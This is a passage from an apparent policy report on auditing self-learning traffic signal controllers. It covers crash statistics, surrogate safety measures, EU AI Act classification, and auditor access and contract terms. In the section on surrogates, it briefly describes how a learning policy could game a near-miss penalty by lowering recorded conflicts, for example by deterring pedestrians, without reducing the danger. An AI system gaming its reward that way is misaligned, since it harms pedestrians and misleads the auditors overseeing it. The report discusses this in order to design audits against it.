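Most of the rules concern time. Engineers calculate the minimum crossing time by dividing the width of the road by an assumed walking speed. At 1.2 metres a second, a 14-metre crossing takes just under 12 seconds. At 0.8 metres a second, which is closer to a frail person's pace, it takes 17.5 seconds. These figures and those in the next paragraph are illustrative.

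The yellow interval must be long enough that a driver who is too close to stop can reach the junction before red. A common formula divides the car's stopping distance by its speed, giving t + v/2a, where t is the reaction time, v the speed and a the deceleration. For a car at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the result is 3.3 seconds. The all-red interval is the distance a late car must cover to clear the junction, divided by its speed. For 26 metres at the same speed, that is about 1.9 seconds.

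An auditor should count every breach of these rules rather than rely on averages, because the average crossing time can be long enough even when a few crossing times are too short. The illustrative network runs almost 270,000 signal cycles a week, so a fault in one cycle in 100,000 would occur two or three times a week. The protective hardware should prevent such faults, so a single breach means that the hardware or its settings have failed, and the city should act without waiting for a trend.

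Surrogate measures of safety, such as near misses, need to be tracked over time. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) gives two common definitions of a near miss. Time-to-collision is the time left until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving the area where their paths cross and the other arriving there. In Doha, Nader Nezhad and Mohammed counted a conflict as severe if either value fell below one second. Other surrogates include red-light running, pedestrian waiting times, and the minutes per day that a queue of traffic stands across a railway crossing. For waiting times, the auditor should look at the longest waits as well as the average, because the longest waits are most likely to tempt people to cross on red.

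The city ultimately wants to prevent crashes, so it should count them by severity and type of road user. Lund University's *Surrogate Measures of Safety* lists the weaknesses of crash counts: crashes are random and few, official records miss many of them, and reports written afterwards can lack important details. It also says that waiting passively for accidents as a routine part of safety work is unethical.

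The same tiers apply to other networks. The limits themselves depend on local rules and equipment, so the table lists only the quantities.

| Network | Rules never to be broken | Surrogate measures | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Minimum pressure throughout the network, disinfectant level within its range | Brief dips towards the minimum, sudden pressure swings, reports of discoloured water | Contamination, illness, burst mains |
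| District heating | Minimum temperature of stored hot water, maximum pipe pressure | Hours spent close to either limit, buildings that heat up too slowly | Legionnaires' disease, scalds, homes without heat in freezing weather |
| Electricity | Voltage and line current within limits, protective relays switched on | Time spent close to a limit, relay trips, unusually frequent switching | Fires, electric shocks, power cuts by length and by number of people affected |

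### The empirical Bayes method

Comparing crashes before and after a change can mislead, because cities often install new signals where crashes have recently been high. Some of those high counts are due to chance and would have fallen anyway, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. An auditor of a learning system can make the opposite mistake if the approved version happened to run in a year with unusually few crashes, because a return to the usual number will look like a safety regression.

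The empirical Bayes method corrects for this by combining a junction's own record with the record of similar junctions. Jin, Chowdhury and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the impacts of crash prediction models on quantifying safety effectiveness*, set out the steps. First, the analyst fits a model that predicts crashes from traffic volume and road layout, using junctions that did not receive the new system. The expected number of crashes at a treated junction in the "before" period is then a weighted average:

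expected = w × predicted + (1 − w) × observed, with w = 1 / (1 + predicted / k)

The dispersion parameter k is larger when similar junctions vary less, so the model's prediction should get more weight. The analyst then scales the expected number of crashes to the "after" period, allowing for its length and any change in traffic. This gives the number of crashes that would probably have happened without the new system.

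Suppose a junction had 18 crashes in three years and the model predicted 12 (all figures are illustrative). If k is 6, then w is one third, and the expected number is 16. The "after" period lasts two years with slightly more traffic, and the model's prediction for it is 8.4, or 70 per cent of the earlier 12. Without the new system, the junction would therefore have had about 70 per cent of 16 crashes, or 11.2. If it actually had 10, the ratio of actual to expected crashes is 0.89. A plain comparison of the yearly averages, 6 before and 5 after, would have given 0.83 and overstated the benefit.

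This ratio, calculated over many junctions, is a crash modification factor. A factor of 0.89 means 11 per cent fewer crashes than expected, and a factor above 1 means more.

### Crash studies of adaptive signals

The best-known favourable result comes from Virginia. *Estimation of the Safety Effects of an Adaptive Traffic Signal Control System* (Ma, Fontaine and colleagues, 2015) applied the empirical Bayes method to 47 intersections and found a factor of 0.83 for all crashes. The standard error was 0.05, so the true value probably lies between about 0.73 and 0.93. The change in fatal and injury crashes was not statistically significant.

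A later federal study, *Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (Avelar, Park and colleagues, 2021), covered three states and used several statistical methods. In Virginia, the study found a crash modification factor of 0.867 for all crashes (significant only at the 10 per cent level) and 0.642 for fatal and severe crashes. In Florida and Texas, it found no statistical evidence of a change, except for a large fall in rear-end crashes.

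Pennsylvania's results were less encouraging. In *Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Tang, Gayah and Donnell (2020) estimated factors of 1.078 for all crashes, 1.142 for angle crashes (between vehicles on crossing paths) and 0.995 for fatal and injury crashes. None of these results was statistically significant.

Smaller studies give more favourable results but depend on very few crashes. *Safety Analysis and Crash Modification Factors of an Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (Osorio and Benekohal, 2019) examined six intersections on one road in Champaign, Illinois. It found a crash modification factor of 0.67 for fatal and injury crashes between vehicles, which was not significant at the 95 per cent level, and almost no change in total crashes. CMF Clearinghouse's *Install adaptive traffic signal control* (2018) gives a factor of 0.6 for the same kind of crash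 at nine Pittsburgh sites with Surtrac. That factor is based on 30 crashes before installation and 13 after, so three more crashes in the later period would have raised it to about 0.74.

Larger samples also leave the effect on crashes uncertain. In Florida, Kitali compared 42 adaptive intersections with 47 others and estimated that the new signals multiplied total crashes by 0.948, a fall of about 5 per cent, with a standard error of 0.003. So small an error is hard to accept, because the study's averages imply roughly 2,600 crashes after installation, and chance alone makes a count of that size uncertain by about 2 per cent. Average crashes at the adaptive intersections also fell by 39 per cent, far more than the estimated effect of the signals, and Kitali's presentation does not explain the difference. In South Carolina, Jin and colleagues studied one type of adaptive system at 65 intersections,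 and their estimates for total crashes ranged from a 50 per cent fall on one road to a 20 per cent rise on another.

All these studies evaluate the installation of older systems that optimise under fixed rules. A factor of 0.83 for replacing ordinary signals in Virginia does not measure the difference between version 1 and version 60 of a learned policy. Tang and colleagues found that the effect stayed steady in the years after installation, but their estimates were too uncertain to rule out a modest decline, and the systems were not relearning their policies.

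Research on signals that engineers keep retiming comes closer. The National Academies' *Crash Modification Factors for Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) examined six main roads in Virginia, Utah and Georgia where engineers adjusted signal timings using regular reports that software produced from the controllers' logs. The study compared at least three years of crashes before this practice began with two or three years afterwards. The factors for all crashes (above 1 means more crashes) were 0.80 and 0.93 in Virginia, 0.99 and 1.22 in Utah, and 1.33 and 1.34 in Georgia. The study could not establish which features of the roads or the retiming explained the differences. It advises agencies to keep monitoring both surrogate measures and crash records to check that safety has not deteriorated.

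The Doha study, also from 2026, is the only one of these in which engineers chose adaptive settings specifically for safety. Besides the fall in red-light entries, total conflicts per 10,000 vehicles fell by 15 to 20 per cent, and rear-end conflicts did not increase. Nader Nezhad and Mohammed give no crash results or confidence intervals, so the study supports changing the settings but does not show how many crashes the change prevented.

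### Why crash counts come too late

The illustrative network has 160 crashes a year. Suppose a new policy raises the true rate by 10 per cent, and the auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this (the "power" of the test) with no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The test is one-sided because the auditor looks only for an increase. We also assume for now that the baseline rate is known exactly.

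The standard deviation of a random crash count is roughly the square root of the expected count. At the old rate, the expected count over four years is 640, with a standard deviation of about 25. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, the auditor sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above 640, at about 682. At the higher rate, the expected count is 704, with a standard deviation of about 26.5. The threshold is 0.84 standard deviations below 704, so the count will exceed it about 80 per cent of the time. With less than four years of data, the chance of detecting the increase falls below 80 per cent.

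In those four years the controller relearns its policy about 200 times. The auditor would learn that the policies had been worse than the baseline on average, but not which policy caused the increase or whether the current one is still dangerous. By then the network would have had about 64 additional crashes.

Several of the assumptions are optimistic. Cities have to estimate the baseline rate from past crashes, which also vary by chance. If the "before" and "after" periods are equally long, each has to last about eight years. The calculation also ignores the uncertainty that weather, traffic and roadworks add to crash rates. For injury crashes, which might make up a quarter of the total (another illustrative figure), the wait would be 16 years even if the baseline were known exactly.

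Crash counts can still show a large rise in the crash rate. If the rate doubled, the same test would require about ten expected crashes, which the network reaches in a little over three weeks. A 50 per cent rise would take a little over two months to detect. The city should keep counting crashes, but it needs faster evidence for any smaller change.

### How well surrogates predict crashes

Surrogates are attractive mainly because they occur more often than crashes. If cameras recorded 200 severe near misses a week on the illustrative network, the auditor would have 640 in just over three weeks instead of four years. Transport agencies already rely on surrogates for this reason. When Florida DOT evaluated new pedestrian signals at 14 locations, it used near misses from video because no crash data existed yet. But the shorter wait helps only if a 10 per cent rise in near misses means roughly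 a 10 per cent rise in crashes.

A good deal of evidence links conflicts to crashes. A literature review in *Preemptive crash risk reduction through a real-time cost-based safety prediction model* (Chan, Nassir and colleagues, 2025) describes several studies in which conflicts correlated with past crashes. One study found post-encroachment time effective when researchers counted only very short intervals. In another, crash risk estimated from conflicts closely matched the historical record.

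Controller logs can also provide useful surrogates for crashes without video. The National Academies study compared logs with crashes at 42 intersections in three states. Crash risk was lower where more cars arrived during green. It was higher where queues often failed to clear in one green, more vehicles entered on yellow, or drivers turning left found fewer gaps in oncoming traffic.

However, these comparisons are between intersections that differ in many other ways, so they do not prove that changing one of these measures at a given intersection will change its crashes by the same proportion. Near misses and crashes may also have partly different causes. In a near miss, somebody usually brakes or swerves in time, whereas many crashes happen because nobody reacts. For example, a driver looking at a phone may cause a crash at an intersection with few near misses. A policy could therefore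 reduce one kind of event without reducing the other.

Measurement adds further errors. Time-to-collision assumes constant speed and direction, but road users at urban intersections often turn, brake and yield, according to *HERMES* (2026). *HERMES* also cites research in which post-encroachment time remained more reliable than time-to-collision when measured automatically, although both were less reliable than when calculated from road users' true paths.

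Even a simple count can be misleading. At the National Academies' sites, more entries on red were associated with fewer crashes, contrary to earlier research. The detectors could not reliably distinguish dangerous entries from right turns on red, which are often legal in the United States. An auditor who used those counts could have mistaken a rise in red-light running for a safety improvement.

Learning systems make these problems worse. If the reward function penalises near misses recorded by the cameras, the policy may learn to reduce the number recorded without reducing the danger as much. For example, long waits could drive pedestrians away from a crossing, and near misses would fall because fewer people crossed. The auditor should therefore measure near misses per pedestrian crossing as well as in total, track the number of people crossing, and keep at least one measure out of the system's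 training. A camera update can also change the number of recorded near misses even if nothing has changed on the street.

The city can test its surrogates before launch by checking whether the junctions and hours with more near misses also had more crashes in the past. Five years of records from the illustrative network contain about 800 crashes, enough for a rough check across the network but not at each junction.

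Given this uncertainty, a clear rise in near misses is reason enough to stop relearning and investigate, but a fall should not by itself justify relaxing a limit. If the rise is a false alarm, the city loses some efficiency and staff time.

### Fixing the approved baseline

The city has to keep a snapshot of the approved version, which is a complete frozen copy of its software, parameters and internal state. It also has to keep a record of the version's safety performance, measured while that version controls the signals. A shadow run can't provide these measurements because its outputs never affect traffic. The illustrative city could run version 1 for eight weeks without relearning and measure every surrogate. Only about 25 crashes would occur in that time, so the crash baseline has to come from earlier years, adjusted with the empirical Bayes method.

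The baseline must not move with each update. If each weekly version is compared only with the previous one, a deterioration of 0.5 per cent a week would probably never be noticed, yet after a year the system would be about 30 per cent more dangerous. The city should replace the baseline only when it approves a new version after a full assessment, and it should keep the old figures so that the combined effect of several small concessions on safety remains visible.

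Traffic and record-keeping can change while the software stays the same. The National Academies study includes several examples. Traffic fell sharply in 2020 because of the pandemic, and on several roads it had not recovered two or three years later. In May 2019, Utah raised the damage threshold for reporting crashes without injuries from $1,000 to $2,500, which probably removed some minor crashes from the later data. In Georgia, the field marking whether a crash was intersection-related read "true" for every crash at the study sites in 2022 and 2023. An auditor who relied on that field would have found a sudden increase in intersection crashes that was partly or wholly an error in the records.

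Comparison streets, which do not receive the change, can separate its effect from wider trends, but the result depends on choosing them well. On US 29 in Virginia, crashes fell 28 per cent, from 45.7 to 33.0 a year. On the comparison road they fell 32 per cent, from 96.7 to 66.0. The National Academies team used a comparison road only if its earlier crash trend matched that of the treated road closely enough. Otherwise, it adjusted only for traffic volume. The published factor of 0.80, a clear improvement, is what the volume adjustment alone would give. Including the comparison road would have produced about 1.16, a deterioration, on a rough calculation from the study's figures. The auditor and the city should therefore agree on the method and the comparison streets before anyone sees the results.

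They can also test the method on cases where the right answer is known. Jin and colleagues took 24 intersections that never received adaptive control, pretended that a change had occurred at the end of 2014, and checked which models correctly found no effect. The best models accounted for the year-to-year trend in crashes. An auditor can repeat this test on the city's own records. If a method finds a safety regression where nothing changed, it is not yet reliable enough to use in evaluating a vendor.

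### Reporting by subgroup

The total number of crashes can fall while one group of people becomes less safe. Suppose that 16 of the illustrative network's 160 yearly crashes involve pedestrians and 144 involve only vehicles. A new policy moves traffic more smoothly, and crashes between vehicles fall by about 10 per cent, to 130. It also makes pedestrians wait longer, so more of them cross on red, and pedestrian crashes rise by half, to 24. The total still falls from 160 to 154, an improvement of about 4 per cent.

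Pedestrian crashes are also much more likely to cause an injury. If nine in ten do, compared with one in four other crashes, injury crashes rise from about 50 to 54 a year. Auditors would see this increase if they separated crashes by severity and road user, but would recommend keeping the policy if they looked only at total crashes.

Published studies contain similar contrasts. On one South Carolina road, Jin and colleagues estimated 20 per cent more crashes overall but 32 per cent fewer fatal and injury crashes. On one of the Utah roads in the National Academies study, the factor was 0.99 overall but 0.82 for peak hours and 1.06 for the rest of the day, so someone who walks home at night would gain little from the rush-hour improvement.

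At a minimum, the city should report each safety measure separately for pedestrians, cyclists and people in vehicles, and for day and night. It should also compare neighbourhoods with one another, and crossings near schools, hospitals and care homes with other crossings. The smaller the group, the longer it takes to detect a change in its crash rate. With 16 pedestrian crashes a year, even a 50 per cent rise would take about two years to detect. For small groups, the auditor therefore has to rely mostly on waiting times, near misses per crossing and direct observation. Dividing the data into many groups also produces more false alarms, so the city should choose the groups in advance.

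### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance is the largest deterioration the city will accept before it treats a change as a safety regression. It should be zero for the rules in the first tier. The other measures need some tolerance, because no test can prove that two versions are exactly equally safe. Reasonable limits for the illustrative network might allow a 10 per cent increase in severe near misses per crossing, a 5-second increase in the longest pedestrian waits, and a 10 per cent increase in crashes. Each limit would apply separately to each road user group, so that a gain for drivers could not offset a loss for pedestrians.

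Engineers and statisticians have to explain what each option would mean. On the illustrative network, a tolerance of 10 per cent allows 16 additional crashes a year. A tolerance of 1 per cent is stricter, but a city could not enforce it using crash records, because detecting a rise that small would take almost 400 years.

Statistics cannot determine how many additional crashes are acceptable, or who should bear the risk. Measures that protect pedestrians often delay drivers. Texas DOT notes that measures such as exclusive pedestrian phases and leading pedestrian intervals, which give people on foot a head start, often reduce travel efficiency. They can also prevent serious harm. Ionescu (2025), *NYC Pedestrian-Focused Traffic Signals Reduce Injury Crashes by 33%*, a summary of research from Columbia University, reports that a seven-second head start in New York was associated with a one-third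 drop in injury crashes.

One response is to convert both crash risk and time savings into money. Chan and colleagues propose a model that estimates the probability and severity of crashes and expresses the risk as a cost, which the signal controller can weigh against time savings. They tested it in simulation, focusing on conflicts between turning cars and oncoming traffic. *Multi-Objective Multi-Step Adaptive Traffic Control (MOMSATC)* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a later design that adds the risk to pedestrians. An advantage of this approach is that it makes explicit the price a city already puts on crash risk through its signal timings.

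But the price is a political choice, and adding up the costs can hide who bears them. Suppose the illustrative network handles 600,000 vehicle movements a day and a new policy saves two seconds on each, too little for any driver to notice. Together, drivers save about 333 hours a day, worth roughly €1.8 million a year at €15 an hour. If the city values a serious injury at €500,000, the policy would still show a net benefit if it seriously injured three more pedestrians a year.

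Time savings can count heavily in real appraisals. Avelar and colleagues estimated that adaptive signals would return about 25 times their cost even with no safety benefit. A city that judged a system only by its total benefits and costs could therefore approve one that made its streets somewhat more dangerous. In Doha, the engineers set a limit on delay and looked for safety improvements within it. A city can instead set the safety limits first and let the system reduce delay as far as they allow.

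The elected council, or the public body legally responsible for the streets, should choose the tolerance. It should first hear from the people who bear the risk, including pedestrians, cyclists, older residents and disabled people, and then publish its reasons. The operator's engineers can advise on what is achievable, and the auditor can advise on what an audit can detect. The vendor shouldn't set the tolerance, because a generous tolerance protects the vendor from having to withdraw an update. The auditor shouldn't set it either, because they would then be judging the system against their own view of acceptable harm.

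Councillors may find the statistics difficult, and a council under pressure from drivers may choose a tolerance that leaves pedestrians worse off. If specialists decided instead, the pressure would remain and residents would find it harder to see who had given in to it. The city can limit these risks by stating each tolerance as a number of additional injuries a year for each group, and by setting it before the first update, when nobody knows which version would benefit from it.

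## What access the auditor needs and what gives a right to it

The auditor needs evidence to apply the city's measures, baseline and tolerances, and the vendor holds much of it. EU law gives public authorities wide powers to obtain such evidence about high-risk AI systems, but an auditor working for a city has almost none. The city therefore has to write the auditor's access rights into the contract when it buys the system.

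### When infrastructure software is high-risk

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists the areas in which an AI system can be high-risk. Point 2 covers systems "intended to be used as safety components" in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the related recital (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 55*), failures in these networks may endanger life and health "at large scale".

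The software must also count as an AI system, which roughly means that it infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. A controller that relearns its policy meets this definition. The Act does not cover programs that only follow rules written by people, so some older adaptive signals may not qualify.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers them, whatever its purpose.

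Two of the three paragraphs that the same regulation added to Article 6 affect city infrastructure. Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety. The legislators explain in a recital that the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. They also leave the provider to determine a system's intended purpose, which gives vendors a reason to describe their products as efficiency tools.

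### A signal controller sold as a congestion tool

If the vendor of the illustrative network advertises its controller only as a way to shorten queues, the controller has no stated safety purpose, and Article 6(1a) seems to exclude it as performance optimisation. Its status depends on whether a failure would endanger anyone.

The vendor can argue that it would not, because separate hardware enforces the crossing times and prevents conflicting greens. Some draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* support this argument. The Commission sees no direct safety function in software that forecasts electricity demand when other equipment handles the core safety functions. It reasons similarly about a maintenance tool for gas pipelines, because the existing safety systems keep working without it.

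The European Commission's examples for road traffic favour the city. The Commission considers that an AI system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights directly affects road safety. It says a malfunction in a similar system that gives some road users priority could cause gridlock, obstruct ambulances and lead to more accidents at busy junctions. A conflict monitor prevents none of these. The Commission sees no direct safety role for a platform that analyses traffic but triggers no changes.

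Calling the product a congestion tool may not help the vendor either. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission treats software that improves combustion efficiency in household gas appliances as a safety component, even if the provider says its purpose is efficiency. It does so because the software's failure could release carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that a disclaimer against high-risk uses does not protect a provider whose marketing encourages them.

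The controller is therefore probably high-risk, but a vendor could still argue that nobody "intended" it to be a safety component. The gas example comes from the rules on regulated products. For the areas in Annex III, Mondaq reports that the Commission looks first at the purpose the provider states. Article 6(1b) is the city's best answer because it classifies a system by the consequences of failure.

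The Commission's guidelines cannot settle the dispute. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, seven weeks before the legislators signed the amendment. The consultation closed on 23 June, and the Commission had apparently not adopted a final version by October 2026. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

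It is similarly unclear which AI systems count as safety components in other networks. In its draft examples, the Commission includes an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network but excludes a system that forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid, although it accepts that a wrong forecast can affect the grid's stability. The only example that mentions heating is about patrol robots, so it offers little help in classifying software that lowers the supply temperature. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission has noted proposals to extend the category to systems integral to the reliability and continuity of infrastructure, but in May 2026 it considered any amendment premature.

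A vendor may also claim the exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption is hard to justify for software that sets the lights 960 times a day at each intersection. A vendor that relies on it must document its reasoning before sale, and national authorities can ask for the document. The city should require a copy before it signs the contract.

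### Dates and older systems

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. The Act applies to systems already in service by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A city could therefore install a controller in 2029 that is exempt because another city bought the same model in 2026.

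Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation sets no final date for other systems, which could matter for a privately owned water or heating company.

It is also unclear whether weekly relearning changes a system's "design". A vendor could say that the design is the learning method, which has not changed. A city could reply that the design is the policy that controls the lights, which has changed. Cities that buy before December 2027 should require compliance by contract instead of relying on the outcome of this argument.

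### Most vendors assess themselves

Even when the rules apply, no outsider normally checks an infrastructure system before it goes into service. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III go through "internal control". The provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements and declares that the system complies. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor that an EU country designates for this work.

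Internal control weakens the change envelope because the vendor both writes the description of the permitted changes and assesses those changes. The city's auditor may be the first independent person to read the description or the assessment.

The official standards for judging the vendor's work are also incomplete. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The others are in development. An auditor can use a quality-management standard to help check whether the vendor has a procedure for testing updates, but it cannot be used to establish how long a pedestrian may safely wait.

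### What authorities can demand

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that enforce EU product rules. Article 74 of the AI Act gives them full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and test data, including remote access where appropriate. They can also obtain source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other evidence has proved insufficient. General EU product law lets them inspect premises without notice, take samples and reverse-engineer products.

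National authorities keep these powers over infrastructure even when the software runs on a general-purpose AI model. The European Union assigned the Commission's AI Office to supervise many systems whose developer also built the underlying model, but excluded the infrastructure systems listed in Annex III, point 2. A traffic signal controller built on a language model, like Traffic-R1, would therefore remain under national supervision.

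An auditor working for the city has none of these powers. The Act treats the city as a deployer, which entitles it to instructions for use and the logs it controls, but doesn't entitle the city or its auditor to the training data, the source code or a copy of last month's policy. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, which may then investigate, but the complainant cannot insist on an inspection or expect to see the vendor's confidential files. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body investigating crossing times for disabled people, can request documentation through the market surveillance authority.

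A city gains more access if it changes the system so much that it legally becomes the provider. Under the amended Article 25, the original vendor must then supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing and validation, and it can be fined for refusing. This duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system. A company selling a congestion tool has good reason to include such a statement, and the city should try to have it removed.

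If a vendor's high-risk controller uses another company's camera software, the two companies must similarly agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The city's auditor should ask to see this agreement. Without such an agreement, the vendor may be unable to explain why its cameras have started to miss pedestrians.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

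No general federal law in the United States gives a city's auditor access to signal software. The White House's 2025 rules on buying and using AI apply to federal agencies. A 2025 Montana law requires a risk management policy where AI controls a critical infrastructure facility. State public-records laws can give access to documents the city already holds, usually with exceptions for trade secrets. After a serious crash, the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence, but it investigates few road crashes.

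The United Kingdom also has no general AI statute. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, local authorities in Great Britain must study road accidents and take appropriate measures to prevent them. This duty gives a council a reason to audit its signals, but no right to see the vendor's code. Freedom of information law covers records the council holds, subject to exemptions that include trade secrets. In both countries, as in the EU, an auditor's access depends mainly on the contract.

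### What each level of access can reveal

The case for deep access comes mostly from research on AI models. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only choose inputs and observe outputs will miss some failures and struggle to explain others. They recommend "white-box" access to a model's parameters and internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access to its code, data, documentation and internal test results.

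*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) builds on this position and calls for audits based on deep, secure access to non-public information. It proposes four assurance levels, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that would withstand deliberate deception. Both papers concern AI developers, and their evidence does not come from traffic signals. But a city can test the argument by asking which safety regressions each kind of access would expose.

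An auditor who can observe only the system's outputs can still use a video camera to measure green times, waiting times and near misses without the vendor's help. The video also shows people whom the system's own cameras miss and who are therefore absent from the vendor's records, so it can reveal a safety regression even if the vendor's data look normal.

Rare faults are much harder to find this way. If a fault affects a share p of cycles, the chance of seeing no faulty cycle in n cycles is about e^(−np), which falls to 5 per cent when np is 3. An auditor who films one intersection for a day sees 960 cycles. If none is faulty, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that the fault affects fewer than about one cycle in 320. Filming all 40 intersections for a week would cover almost 270,000 cycles and lower that limit to about one in 90,000, but by then the system would have relearned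 its policy. An auditor on the street also can't choose the traffic, and may wait years for an ambulance, a failed camera and a stadium crowd to coincide.

**Queries to a copy.** With a working copy, the auditor can create those conditions. In the earlier example, a weight fell from 12.1 to 11.9, and one pedestrian facing 12 queuing cars stopped getting a green. An auditor who runs the same tests on both versions finds the difference immediately if the tests include that combination.

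Auditors have to select their tests because the number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of inputs. An intersection with 0 to 20 cars queuing on each of four approaches and 0 to 5 people waiting at each of four crossings has 21⁴ × 6⁴, or about 252 million, possible situations. At 1,000 queries a second, testing all of them takes almost three days for one intersection and nearly four months for 40 tested one after another. Real policies also use data on speeds, waiting times and neighbouring intersections, which increases the number further.

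The copy of the system that the auditor tests must match the version on the street. SCOOT's compiler fault affected the release build but not the debug build, so tests on the debug build would have missed it. If the vendor hosts the copy, the auditor needs proof that it has not been changed. Tests on an exact copy still cannot reveal a misaligned camera or show how pedestrians will react to a longer wait.

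In the simplified policy, an auditor who can read the weight of 11.9 can calculate, without searching, that the policy will favor 12 cars over one pedestrian. For larger policies, the auditor can use the parameters to search for inputs that produce the longest waits. For some small policies, mathematical methods can prove that a limit holds for every input within a stated range, but these methods become difficult as policies grow.

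Training data can explain why a policy changed. If recorded pedestrian requests fell by a fifth but separate counts of pedestrians stayed level, the policy may have been trained on data distorted by its own failure to serve them. The data can also show whether test traffic entered the training set or the vendor changed the reward for shorter queues. Training data does not reveal faults in the code that turns the policy's choices into signal commands.

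The auditor needs the code for each update and the vendor's development records. By comparing two releases line by line, the auditor can find a removed safety mask, a changed time limit or a new kind of priority that no test triggered. Fault reports and internal test results can show that the vendor knew about a problem before the city did. A public summary, such as TRL's version history for SCOOT, cannot show how often each fault occurred or when staff first noticed it.

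The code an auditor reads may differ from what is installed. It also reveals little about how a learned policy behaves, because that depends mostly on the policy's parameters. The completeness of development records depends on how carefully people kept them.

**Staff and sites.** Some safety regressions have causes outside the software. A technician may replace a conflict monitor and load the wrong table of permitted movements, or an operator may switch to a manual plan every Friday because the learned one causes queues. In Melbourne, staff had locked some of the maximum-flow values that SCATS would otherwise have relearned. Interviews and visits to roadside cabinets can reveal and explain such changes. They cannot measure a small rise in risk across 40 intersections, and people may leave out practices that embarrass them.

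Each kind of access provides information the others don't, so a city should not assume that source code covers the rest. For the illustrative network, the minimum should be independent video, a test copy, the parameters and training data of each weekly version, and visits to a sample of cabinets. The auditor could ask for source code after a vendor release, a failed test or an unexplained result on the street. Limiting requests to these cases costs less than reviewing all the code every week and gives the vendor fewer reasons to refuse.

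### Contract terms

The city has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. After installation, replacing the vendor may mean new cabinets, new cameras and months of disruption, so the vendor can refuse a request for access made then at little risk. The table gives draft contract terms for the illustrative network. The time limits are examples, and a lawyer would need to adapt the wording to local law.

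| Subject | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Snapshots on demand | The vendor keeps a snapshot of every version used on the street for five years and gives the auditor any of them within two working days of a request |
| Notice of updates | The vendor announces each release 20 working days in advance, with a full list of changes and its test results. Urgent repairs need notice on the same day. Each weekly policy comes with an automatic notice giving its version number and test results |
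| Test copy | The vendor supplies a working copy of the release build, which the auditor can run without showing the vendor the test scenarios |
| Logs | The city owns all records that the system creates about its streets and receives them in a documented format that other software can read |
| People, sites and suppliers | The auditor may interview the staff responsible for the system and inspect equipment. The vendor obtains the same rights from its subcontractors |
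| Publication | The auditor may publish all findings. The vendor has 15 working days to identify errors and trade secrets, but may not veto a conclusion. Warnings of immediate danger do not have to wait |
| Change of supplier | The vendor's duties continue for five years after the contract ends and pass to any company that takes over its business. The vendor hands over all logs and the last approved snapshot before it receives its final payment |

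Five years of weekly versions make 260 snapshots. At an illustrative 2 gigabytes each, all 520 gigabytes would fit on an ordinary hard drive, so storage is not a good reason to keep only the latest version. The city could deposit the snapshots with an independent custodian in case the vendor goes bankrupt. The deposit should include the software, licences and instructions needed to run the snapshots.

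The last term binds the old vendor but not a competitor that wins the next contract, so the city has to put the same access terms in the new tender. Otherwise, the auditor could have the old system's complete history but no comparable record of its replacement.

Cities can draw on the EU's voluntary model contractual clauses for public procurement of AI, updated in 2025, which have one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The high-risk version largely follows the requirements of the AI Act and also addresses audits and rights over data sets. The clauses leave matters such as intellectual property, payment and liability to the main contract. A city with a learning system should add its own terms on weekly snapshots, a private test copy and publication, because the general clauses do not deal with a policy that changes every week.

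The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly American public agencies started by San José in 2023, offers shorter templates, including a fact sheet on which the vendor describes its AI system and a vendor agreement that an agency can attach to a purchase. The fact sheet works well for comparing bidders, but for a learning system it has the same weakness as a certificate, because it describes the system on the day someone filled it in. The city should require a new sheet and a list of changes with every release.

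A small city may find that no vendor accepts all these terms. It can join with other cities to buy the same product, or give bidders extra points for better access. If it has to give something up, it loses less by giving up source code than by giving up snapshots or a test copy. Without a snapshot, nobody can recreate a policy that the vendor has deleted, so an auditor can't test it later.

### Trade secrets, privacy and network security

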